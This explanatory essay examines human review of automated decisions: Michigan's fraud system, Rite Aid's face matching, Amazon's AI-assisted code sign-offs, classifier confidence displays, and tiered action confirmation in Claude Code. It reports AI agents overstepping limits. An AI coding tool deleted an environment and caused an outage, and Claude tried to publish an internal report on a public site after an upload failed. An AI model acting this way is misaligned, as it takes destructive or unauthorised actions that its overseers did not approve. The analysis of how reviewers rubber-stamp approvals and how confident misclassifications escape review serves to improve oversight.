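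The 44% is a poor estimate of how often careful reviewers err, because staff could make fraud findings by applying the same logic trees as the software. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, states that the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5%. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of those reversals. Without those findings, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. An examiner who follows the software's rule will repeat its error even if she is alert and does not tend to defer to computers.

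Some staff involvement was also very slight, in that a person might open a case and leave the software to decide it. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but according to the log, the software made the final status changes within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An organisation that wants to know how much its reviewers contribute would need a better record than a person's name in the file.

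People rechecking the decisions could also add information by looking beyond the file. In 15% of the interim reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file.

A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not due, but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. The reversal rates therefore measure the share of accusations the agency could not support, which is somewhat different from the share of accused people who had done nothing wrong. For a claimant facing a fourfold penalty, however, the fraud finding accounted for most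 of the amount owed.

### Twenty-two months

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees used for fraud findings and that nobody acted on his advice, according to the same federal court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The head of the modernisation project testified that he and Geskey had checked whether the system tended to treat every overpayment as fraud and found that it did not. The director, who received updates on the project every week or two, said she had been unaware of any issues despite the bad press.

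Steve Gray, a law professor, told Michigan Public (2015) that he noticed a surge in fraud cases at about the time the agency introduced the system. Several people who sued said they learned of the fraud finding against them only when the agency took a tax refund or demanded payment, although the court noted that one of them had admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

The director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. FOX 17 (2015) reported that by September, staff had rechecked 7,328 cases that had been waiting for a hearing before a judge and affirmed 582 of them, or about 8%, as fraud. This is some evidence that people could have caught the errors earlier, although the staff rechecking these cases knew that the system was under suspicion, which an examiner in 2013 would not have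 known.

The US Department of Labor formally concluded in November 2015 that the automated findings broke federal rules. Michigan's unemployment agency finished its own review in August 2017, nearly four years after MiDAS began deciding cases, and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A state court approved a further $20 million settlement in January 2024.

A federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors in 2023, finding that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of any clearly established law (Sutton, 2023). The decision concerned the supervisors' liability and the notice that claimants had received, so it does not affect the error rates.

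Michigan has since put people back in charge of the decision. Trained staff now investigate every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). State law also forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Human decisions can still be wrong, however. In the year to September 2016, judges changed the agency's decision in 41% of appealed cases, although people are more likely to appeal decisions that look wrong, and some of these cases may have concerned decisions from the MiDAS period.

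### Face matches in Rite Aid's shops

Unlike Michigan, which took the person out of many decisions, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid kept a person in every decision but gave that person little means of checking. Its software compared customers' faces, captured on camera, with a watchlist of people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing, and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint alleging that these alerts led staff to follow, search, accuse and expel innocent customers. Rite Aid settled, so the details below are allegations that no court tested at trial.

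Staff were supposed to check each match before acting on it. An alert generally showed the watchlist photograph beside the new image, with an instruction such as "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Staff were supposed to follow the instruction only if they believed the match was correct, and to call out the name on the watchlist entry before telling anyone to leave.

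In practice, most entries had no name by July 2020, which made that step impossible. The software calculated a confidence score for each match, but the alerts generally did not show it. The company never trained staff to compare faces and did not require them to ask for identification. Staff were formally allowed to reject an alert but often lacked the information they needed to do so.

Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few shops without measuring false matches, then expanded to hundreds. It told security staff to add as many people as possible to the watchlist, which grew to at least tens of thousands of entries. It regularly used blurred or badly lit images, and it generally kept the images indefinitely. Its first system had no way to record whether an alert was right, but Rite Aid later switched to a vendor whose software let staff mark bad matches.

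A single bad photograph could cause errors across the country. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx uploaded an image that produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and it was always "Bad Match". They had correctly identified the error perhaps 30 times, but the entry stayed active, so each new employee who received an alert had to discover the mistake again. In another case, one image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days.

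At Rite Aid, some staff rejected bad matches, but their corrections did not prevent more of them because the company had no reliable procedure for removing the images that caused them. The failure in Michigan was different because staff there often applied the same rule as the software.

The complaint describes some errors that a person could have caught at a glance. Employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to an image that staff described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair", and realised the mistake only afterwards. Other matches were probably much harder to check, since people often misjudge unfamiliar faces even in clear photographs. For a blurred image, asking for identification would have been more useful than looking more closely.

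When an alert told employees only to observe a customer or offer service, they more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing them. Automation bias does not explain why they went further than the system had instructed. Better training on how often the software was wrong might have reduced false accusations, but some of the harm came from how employees treated people they suspected.

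The company's employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020 and complained about alerts from distant shops. An executive told the software vendor that an image uploaded that day had already caused "dozens of false alerts", and customers complained too. But staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts in that period. They may have ignored those alerts or acted on them without recording it, so nobody can calculate the system's precision from the company's data.

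Rite Aid used facial recognition from at least 2012 until 2020, and the FTC sued in 2023. According to the FTC's summary, the proposed settlement banned the company from using the technology for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2024) sets out the agreed terms. Michigan restored human decisions after its errors, whereas this settlement removed the software. Because the matches were unreliable and employees were untrained, having more of them review the same alerts would probably have achieved little.

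### New sign-offs at Amazon

Amazon is a more recent example of a company adding human approval after a failure, but the evidence that missing review caused it is much weaker. In March 2026, its shopping site had several outages, including one of about six hours in which customers could not check out or see prices. An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a recent "trend of incidents" and named new uses of AI without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

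Amazon then required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Adding a check after an outage does not show that the lack of one caused it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon also disputes how much AI was involved, saying that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that an engineer had acted on inaccurate information rather than deploying faulty AI-written code. If so, a second engineer reading the code might not have noticed anything wrong.

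A similar dispute concerns an earlier incident at Amazon's cloud computing division. A service went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after Kiro, an AI coding tool, deleted and recreated an environment, according to eWeek's *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon described the outages that month as "extremely limited" and has tended to treat such incidents as problems of access. The two explanations are compatible, because a tool can delete an environment only if it has permission.

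The new rule could also lead to careless approval, because it identifies who is responsible for each change without giving that person time to read it. If AI-assisted changes multiply and every one needs a senior engineer's signature, Amazon's senior engineers may approve many of them without comment, as reviewers did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Why missed attacks rarely become cases

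These records are most useful for showing how harm can happen. Michigan's examiners applied the rule they should have questioned, and Rite Aid's employees repeatedly rejected the same photograph without getting anyone to remove it. A designer can check for both problems in a new system without knowing how common they are.

Investigations of failures cannot show how common failures are, because organisations do not investigate automated decisions that work well. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, acknowledges that any list of AI mishaps may be cherry-picked and leave out a much larger number of cases in which the tools helped. He still thinks AI is probably making matters worse, but calls his argument largely theoretical.

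These investigations also cannot establish what human reviewers would have missed. That would require people to decide some comparable cases without the software, like the control group in Bono's trial. Michigan comes closest, but its investigators handled different cases and could use the same rules as the software.

The errors that become public are not representative. MiDAS and Rite Aid's cameras wrongly flagged people who could complain, hire a lawyer or call a journalist. Amazon's customers noticed its outages within minutes. When a classifier wrongly closes an alert about a stolen password, there is no bill or broken page for anyone to notice. An investigator may trace a later breach to that alert, but only if the breach is discovered and the logs still exist.

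Even Michigan's review could not show how much fraud MiDAS had missed. The agency rechecked 62,784 accusations of fraud, enough to estimate how often they were unsupported, but the review did not cover claims that MiDAS had passed as honest. The same verification bias affects security teams' records.

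## Showing the classifier's confidence

Rite Aid's alerts to employees generally didn't include a confidence score. Adding one would have been easy and might have made some employees hesitate before calling the police. But a score helps only if it is lower when the system is wrong, and if people use it to reject the wrong verdicts rather than trusting all of them slightly more or less.

### What a confidence figure means

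If a classifier scores an email 0.03 for "malicious", it labels the email benign with 97% confidence. The figure is calibrated if labels given at 97% confidence turn out to be right 97% of the time. To check this, a team takes verdicts with known outcomes, groups them by confidence and counts how many were right. A hypothetical classifier might produce this reliability table from 1,000 verdicts:

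| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 |
| 95% | 300 | 264 | 88% | 7 |
| 99% | 400 | 384 | 96% | 3 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each group's gap by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = (0.1 × 2) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.4 × 3) = 5.5 percentage points

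A confidence figure can have a low ECE without being useful. If 950 of 1,000 reported emails are harmless, a program that labels every email "benign, 95%" has an ECE of zero and catches no attacks. Reviewers need confidence to be lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on detectors of malicious instructions aimed at AI models, cites a related argument that a low ECE does not limit the harm from errors, because the average ignores where in the range of scores the errors fall.

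The confidence score is also easy to misread when attacks are rare. If 2% of alerts in a queue are attacks, an alert labelled "benign, 95%" has a 5% chance of being an attack, which is two and a half times the average.

### Fitted scores and scores a model writes

Raw scores are often too high, but a team can correct them using past outcomes. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) corrected the scores of a neural network that forecast rain. They used isotonic regression, which converts raw scores into the rates observed in past data while keeping the scores in order. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, and accuracy barely changed.

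A large language model can also write a confidence figure when asked for one. It generates this number the way it generates any other text, without comparing it with past results. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models how likely it was that code they had just written was secure, then tested the code. The models were overconfident. The study probably overstates this, because the prompt told the models to assume that the code worked, while the researchers counted non-working code as insecure. The models were also fairly old, and they were judging their own code rather than someone else's.

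A team can correct written figures in the same way. If verdicts marked "95%" prove right 80% of the time, the screen can show 80%. But the team needs to know which past verdicts were right, and an organisation that automatically closes "benign" alerts has no such record for them. It can therefore calibrate only the confidence shown for alarms, although attacks get through when "benign" verdicts are wrong.

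### When attacks change

A correction to a classifier's confidence that is fitted to past attacks may not suit new ones. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image and other general classifiers on subtypes missing from their training data. Recalibrating on familiar subtypes reduced the extra overconfidence on unfamiliar ones in all 20 combinations of dataset and model, but 3.3 to 19.4 percentage points remained. The correction relies on past examples that resemble the new item, and an unfamiliar subtype has almost none. A correction strong enough for the unfamiliar items made confidence too low on the familiar ones.

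Recalibration can make errors look more certain. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted a correction on one collection of chest X-rays and applied it to another. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings.

Security classifiers have similar problems. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes models that still ranked attacks above normal traffic fairly well on data from a later period, but caught only 8% of the attacks at their old threshold. A team could fix much of this by choosing a new threshold with recent data. The models caught no attacks from families missing from their training data, yet a standard performance score stayed above 0.998 because nearly all the traffic was harmless.

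*Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift* (2026) tested a malware classifier on types of software that differed from its training data. The classifier was right only 58% of the time, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.49), so showing it to analysts would not have helped them decide which verdicts to doubt. *VX-One* (2026) studied perimeter security alerts and found that calibration corrections fitted to past data worked while conditions stayed the same. After conditions changed, the corrections only reduced calibration error from 55.3 points to 54.9. A team that recalibrates every month could therefore still show its analysts misleading confidence figures when a new attack arrives.

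### Trust, corrections and accuracy

A confidence display can change how much people trust the verdicts, how often they overrule the wrong ones, and how accurate the final decisions are, but these do not always improve together. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that people followed an AI model more often when its confidence was high, but that their final decisions were no more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes this to people struggling with the same cases on which the model had low confidence, so that even when they knew to doubt the model, they had no better answer of their own.

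Better calibration may also go unnoticed. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 used repayment forecasts to decide whether to approve loans. Calibrating the forecasts changed neither people's trust ratings nor how closely their decisions followed the model. The raw forecasts were only six to nine points off on average, which may have been too little to notice.

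People did follow the model more closely when the researchers distorted the calibrated figures to offset the way people misjudge probabilities, for example by showing roughly 90% for a true 80%. The same formula would display a 5% chance of an attack as about 2%. That might give an analyst the right degree of concern, but it would mislead anyone who used the displayed number to set a rule. The experiment did not test whether following the model more closely improved people's decisions.

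In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a much larger effect. They asked 184 people to answer 20 logic puzzles, then showed them a simulated AI answer marked high, medium or low confidence and let them revise their answers. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence was calibrated and by only two where it was miscalibrated.

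But "calibrated" here meant that the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. A model that is calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong on one in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. The 20-point gain is best read as an upper limit, because labels that always reveal whether the answer is right are far more informative than any real confidence score.

The miscalibrated cases are more relevant to security. A rough conversion of the published ratios suggests that people who had first answered correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer about a third of the time when its confidence was high and about an eighth of the time when it was low. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful. A confidence display can therefore make reviewers defer more to the AI on the errors they most need to catch.

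*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured trust, corrections and accuracy among university students. In each, the AI was right on six of ten questions. Some groups saw its estimated probability for every possible answer, and others saw an explanation written by a language model.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Trust (1–5) | AI errors corrected | Final accuracy |
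|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation | 3.95 | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 4.54 | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing more | – | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation | 4.45 | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 4.00 | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The 57.0% follows from the group's other results.)

On the visual puzzles, none of the differences between displays in the table was statistically significant. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities corrected somewhat more of the AI's errors than those who saw only its answers, but they also accepted fewer of its correct answers (55% compared with 62.5%), so their accuracy did not improve. The language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which makes a probability display a poor guide. Each group had only 20 people, and none were experts judging their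 usual material.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises earlier research that found people's acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. An analyst who has watched a classifier be right for months may pay little attention when its confidence drops. Even accurate information about reliability is not enough, since Bono's analysts knew how often each type of verdict was right and still missed many attacks labelled "benign".

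### Studies of security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for AI recommendations about alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. One style, the counterfactual, described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. Another, the hybrid, showed a confidence bar that participants could expand into a written reason.

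| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Accuracy was lowest when participants saw only the AI's confidence, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. However, everyone had some form of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a confidence bar is better than nothing. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but the questionnaire measured how much people trusted the system, and more trust is not necessarily more appropriate. Likewise, a changed decision could be a correction or a new mistake. The results do not include accuracy on alerts where the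 AI was wrong, which would be the best measure of deference.

The reported test statistic for accuracy is also surprisingly large for 96 judgments per style. It is 18.4, while a rough calculation gives an expected value of about 3 if the alerts were about equally difficult. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the recommendations as preliminary, and the accuracy differences need to be replicated in a larger study.

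Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, consider how confidence should relate to the cost of mistakes. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest rule is to escalate any alert whose chance of being an attack is at least:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack) = 1 / 11 ≈ 9.1%

An analyst who sees "30% likely to be an attack" and closes the alert because 30% is less than half has therefore made an expensive choice. The researchers simulated three rules on a public set of network records, using two classifiers:

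| Escalate if the chance of attack is at least | Logistic regression: missed / false alarms | Random forest: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (raw score) | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| 70% (raw score) | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| 9.1% (calibrated score) | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir describe these rules as interfaces, and they use the 70% rule to represent analysts who trust a raw confidence display too much. But they tested the rules without any analysts, and left a study they had designed for 40 participants to future work. The simulation shows the effect of a lower threshold, which software could apply without showing anyone a confidence score.

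The claim that a misaligned display substantially increases missed attacks also holds for only one of the classifiers. With the random forest, the 70% rule missed just 109 more attacks than the 50% rule and cost slightly less overall. An added safety rule, which escalates alerts with a 45% to 55% chance of being an attack, never changes a decision because the 9.1% threshold already escalates them. The simulation leaves out the natural comparison for such a low threshold, which is escalating every alert.

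### Explanations and deciding first

An explanation can help more than a confidence figure if it gives the reviewer something to check. An analyst can test "benign because the sender's domain matches the supplier's" in seconds, but has nothing specific to check in "no suspicious indicators found". In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between human and AI answers by 12%, whereas the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

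This may be why explanations worked well on Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, where both the question and the explanation were text. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment on visual puzzles, in which 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence in their own answers rose only after the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. An organisation that judged explanations by how confident its analysts felt could easily choose an unhelpful one.

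Other results are weaker or negative. Zhang and colleagues tested explanations on only nine people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they reported relying on the AI. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts can make analysts rely too much on the AI or become sceptical of it, so small design choices may matter as much as whether an explanation appears.

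Explanations add little time to each review. In Rajhans's experiment, counterfactuals took 2.8 seconds longer per alert than a confidence bar, which would add about 47 minutes to a day with 1,000 alerts. The hybrid style would add about 12 minutes.

A stricter alternative is to hide the classifier's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that make people think before accepting AI advice. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. A manager who chose a review screen by staff preference might therefore pick the one that reduces over-reliance least.

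Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's output can still defer to it. All of Fregosi and colleagues' participants answered first, yet many gave up correct answers when the AI's confidence was high. Deciding first seems to help most when the reviewer has formed a firm opinion. In Cohen and colleagues' 27-person experiment, people adopted a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they were most sure. But a confident reviewer can be wrong, and a stubborn one will also reject good advice.

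The main drawback is that someone has to examine each item properly, which most organisations could do for only a small share of their alerts.

### Confident errors that reach nobody

Many organisations would prefer to choose that share by confidence, leaving high-confidence verdicts to the classifier and having people review the rest. Cohen and colleagues estimated what this might achieve on their visual puzzles by accepting the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise keeping the participant's answer. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of AI errors corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the rule accepted some high-confidence wrong answers to puzzles that participants had got right. They made this estimate afterwards from existing answers, so it may be optimistic.

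In the earlier example, the security team's classifier clears 933 alerts a day, two of them attacks. Suppose the team has a person review every flagged alert and every alert cleared with less than 95% confidence. On an ordinary day, the reviewer sees 15 of the cleared alerts, including one of the attacks. If an attacker then finds a technique that looks like routine administration, and the classifier clears ten such attacks a day at 99.9% confidence, no person reviews them.

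| | Ordinary day | With the new technique |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged alerts (attacks) | 67 (18) | 67 (18) |
| Cleared below 95% confidence (attacks) | 15 (1) | 15 (1) |
| Cleared at 95% or above (attacks) | 918 (1) | 928 (11) |
| Accuracy of the confident clearances | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Attacks that reach a person | 19 of 20 | 19 of 30 |

People review the same 82 alerts as before, and none of the ten new attacks is among them. The classifier's confident clearances are still right 98.8% of the time, above the 95% the team asked for. They could include 48 attacks a day and still be 95% accurate. Since nobody reviews these clearances, the team would not notice if their accuracy fell below 95%.

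Raising the threshold to 99.5% would send people many more harmless alerts and still none of the ten attacks. The classifier rates those attacks harmless with high confidence because, on the features it measures, they look like the harmless activity it has processed thousands of times. Raising the threshold is still reasonable for other reasons. By Chowdhury and Tanvir's formula, 95% is the right cut-off only if a missed attack is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and for many attacks the ratio is probably much higher.

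Routing by confidence therefore misses systematic errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, although it works for those made with low confidence. Even if an alert misclassified with high confidence reached an analyst by another route, a label reading "benign, 99.9%" would make her less likely to question the classification.

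## Human confirmation of irreversible actions

If an organisation can't rely on confidence scores to decide what people should check, it can decide by whether an action is reversible. The AI system takes reversible actions on its own, and a person confirms the rest. This works even when the classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong classification. But the organisation has to know which actions it can undo, and the person has to read what they confirm.

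### What counts as irreversible

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how much of the earlier state someone can restore, what that costs, and whether it happens soon enough. An undo button prevents the harm only if:

time to notice + time to restore < time until the harm occurs

| Action | What someone can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | The alert, with one click | The hours in which nobody stopped the attacker |
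| Merging code | The earlier version, usually within minutes | Data that the new code exposed or corrupted |
| Deleting a database | Everything up to the last working backup, in hours or days | Later records, or everything if there is no backup |
| Publishing a password | Nothing, though its owner can replace it | Whatever someone took before the replacement |
| Revoking an account | Access, soon after the user complains | Work that could not wait |
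| Refusing a person entry | Entry, later | The meeting or flight she missed |

Whether a command does irreversible harm can depend on the circumstances. A developer who resets a project to its last saved version loses nothing if she has just saved her work, but may lose a day's work if she has not. Anthropic now gives Claude Code's classifier the project's current status before such a reset. The classifier also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination, because only a public one exposes it to strangers.

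Closing an alert can have irreversible effects, although it looks like the most reversible action in the table. Suppose an alert about a stolen password arrives at 9:00, the classifier closes it at 9:01, and the attacker finishes copying customer records at 15:00. An analyst could reopen the alert at any time that day, but doing so would prevent the theft only before 15:00. She also has no reason to look, because nobody reports a wrongly closed alert the way an employee who loses access by mistake phones the help desk within the hour.

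A scale that grades only the action itself would rate closing an alert as almost harmless. But a team can't ask a person to confirm every closure, because that would restore the review it automated. It can instead make closures easier to reverse in time, for instance by keeping the logs and reopening a closed alert whenever a new one concerns the same account.

### Tiered confirmation in Claude Code

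Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions partly by whether a developer could undo them. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the developer can review them in version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, unless a narrow rule written by the user already allows them.

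Version control protects only what someone has saved to it, so an agent could still overwrite a morning's unsaved work without triggering a check. Most developers would probably accept this fairly small risk to avoid approving every edit.

The classifier has more than twenty default blocking rules. Some cover permanent loss, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. Others cover actions that are easy to reverse but have lasting effects. For example, an engineer can switch logging back on in seconds, but there will be no record of what happened while it was off.

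When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns control to the person, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended.

Chance false alarms would rarely trigger a rule that calls in a person after three consecutive blocks or twenty in total. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent would need to take about 5,000 of them to collect twenty false alarms. Three blocks in a row suggest either that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't or that the classifier has misunderstood a legitimate task, and a person can help with both. But an agent can delete the wrong database with one command, and if the classifier allows it, nobody is asked to confirm.

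Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Auto mode mostly leaves developers to follow this advice on their own. Its default rules block production deployments, but the classifier can still wrongly treat something the user said as permission. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own hard denies, for example to block deletion of a customer database.

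Tiers are useful mainly because they leave time for the decisions that matter. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a developer spends five seconds on each, approval takes 83 minutes and she examines nothing properly. If only three are hard to undo and she reviews just those, she can spend ten minutes on each and finish in 30 minutes.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) describes the permissions used by Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. Reading needs no approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. This seems the wrong way round, since the effects of a shell command can be much harder to undo than an edit. To compensate, CodeBuddy prompts the user again when a previously approved type of command looks suspicious, but this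 depends on the software recognising the danger.

### Whether people read what they confirm

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Ebert et al. (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, describe a brain-imaging experiment in which the response weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. They also cite a study in which 53% of participants entered their passwords on a banking site despite a security warning.

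Someone may recognise a warning at a glance and still obey it, so weaker brain activity does not necessarily mean worse decisions. A three-week field experiment tested behaviour directly by having 102 students download phone apps every weekday, with instructions to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, and saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average.

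At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Varying the warnings' appearance therefore slowed the decline.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some of them may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. Developers who approve agents' commands learn much the same thing because nearly every command is harmless, and they see far more prompts than the students did. The students also had more reason than developers to keep reading, since more than a third of their warnings concerned risky apps. Blocking was less frequent among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, which fits this pattern, although the comparison was between different people.

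Habituation also spreads from harmless messages to important ones. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who are used to ordinary notifications pay less attention to security warnings that resemble them. This can happen even if they know the difference. Making the warnings look different or require a different kind of response reduced the effect. A prompt to delete a database should therefore not use the same box and button as a prompt to list the files in a folder.

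### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to run a single action, which seems to show that people can pay attention when a decision warrants it. One explanation is that plans are rarer and larger decisions, and they come before the work starts, while the developer is still thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts her after she has moved on.

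Another explanation is that plans are unsatisfactory more often than prompts. A plan contains many choices, and users may reject it just to ask for a revision. Suppose users notice and reject 90% of the plans and 90% of the prompts they don't want, and approve everything else. They would reject 39% of plans if 43% were unsatisfactory, and 3% of prompts if 3.3% were. The entire difference in rejection rates could then arise even if users paid equal attention to both.

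Both explanations are probably partly right, and the rejection rates don't show how much each contributes. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts but has not reported a similar test with plans. A user who rejects a plan because she dislikes its software library has clearly read some of it, but she could still overlook a later step that deletes a database table.

Approval rates can also change for reasons unrelated to attention. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. If it measured both in the same way, the rejection rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the more demanding users may have moved to auto mode.

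Reviewing plans is still a sensible use of a developer's time, because she knows what she wants and can judge whether a plan would achieve it, even though she may have no opinion on a line of shell code. But a plan can't cover everything the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, but a developer reviewing a plan to "share the report" would have seen nothing wrong. Plan approval therefore works best with a separate check on actions that depart from the plan.

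### Stronger forms of confirmation

If clicking "approve" becomes a habit, an organisation can require something harder to do without thinking. The options address different failures:

| Form of confirmation | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Where it does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | One person's haste, or a stolen account | A second person's time, and waiting for her | Both approve out of habit |
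| Delay with undo | A mistake that someone notices soon afterwards | Storage, and slower completion | Published secrets, or mistakes nobody notices |
| Typing the target's name | Acting on the wrong target | A few seconds and some irritation | The right target but a bad decision |
| A reviewer who has not seen the AI verdict | Deference to the AI | A full examination, and more false alarms | Cases that are hard for both |

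The evidence for these forms is mostly indirect, because the experiments on security warnings and AI agents described so far did not compare them.

Requiring two people to approve an action catches few errors if neither reviews it carefully. If each approves 86% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, both will approve about 74% even if their errors are independent, and the second person may review less carefully after seeing the first approval. A company could hide the first decision until the second person has decided. Even without careful review, the rule prevents an attacker who steals one employee's account from approving his own request.

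A delay with undo depends less on people's attention than a confirmation prompt does. When someone deletes a database, the system can make it unavailable at once but keep the data for a week. Suppose people notice 95% of mistaken deletions within that week, because an application stops working or a colleague asks where the records went. Then only 5% become permanent, even if nobody reads the prompt. A reviewer would have to catch 95% of the mistakes before deletion to do as well.

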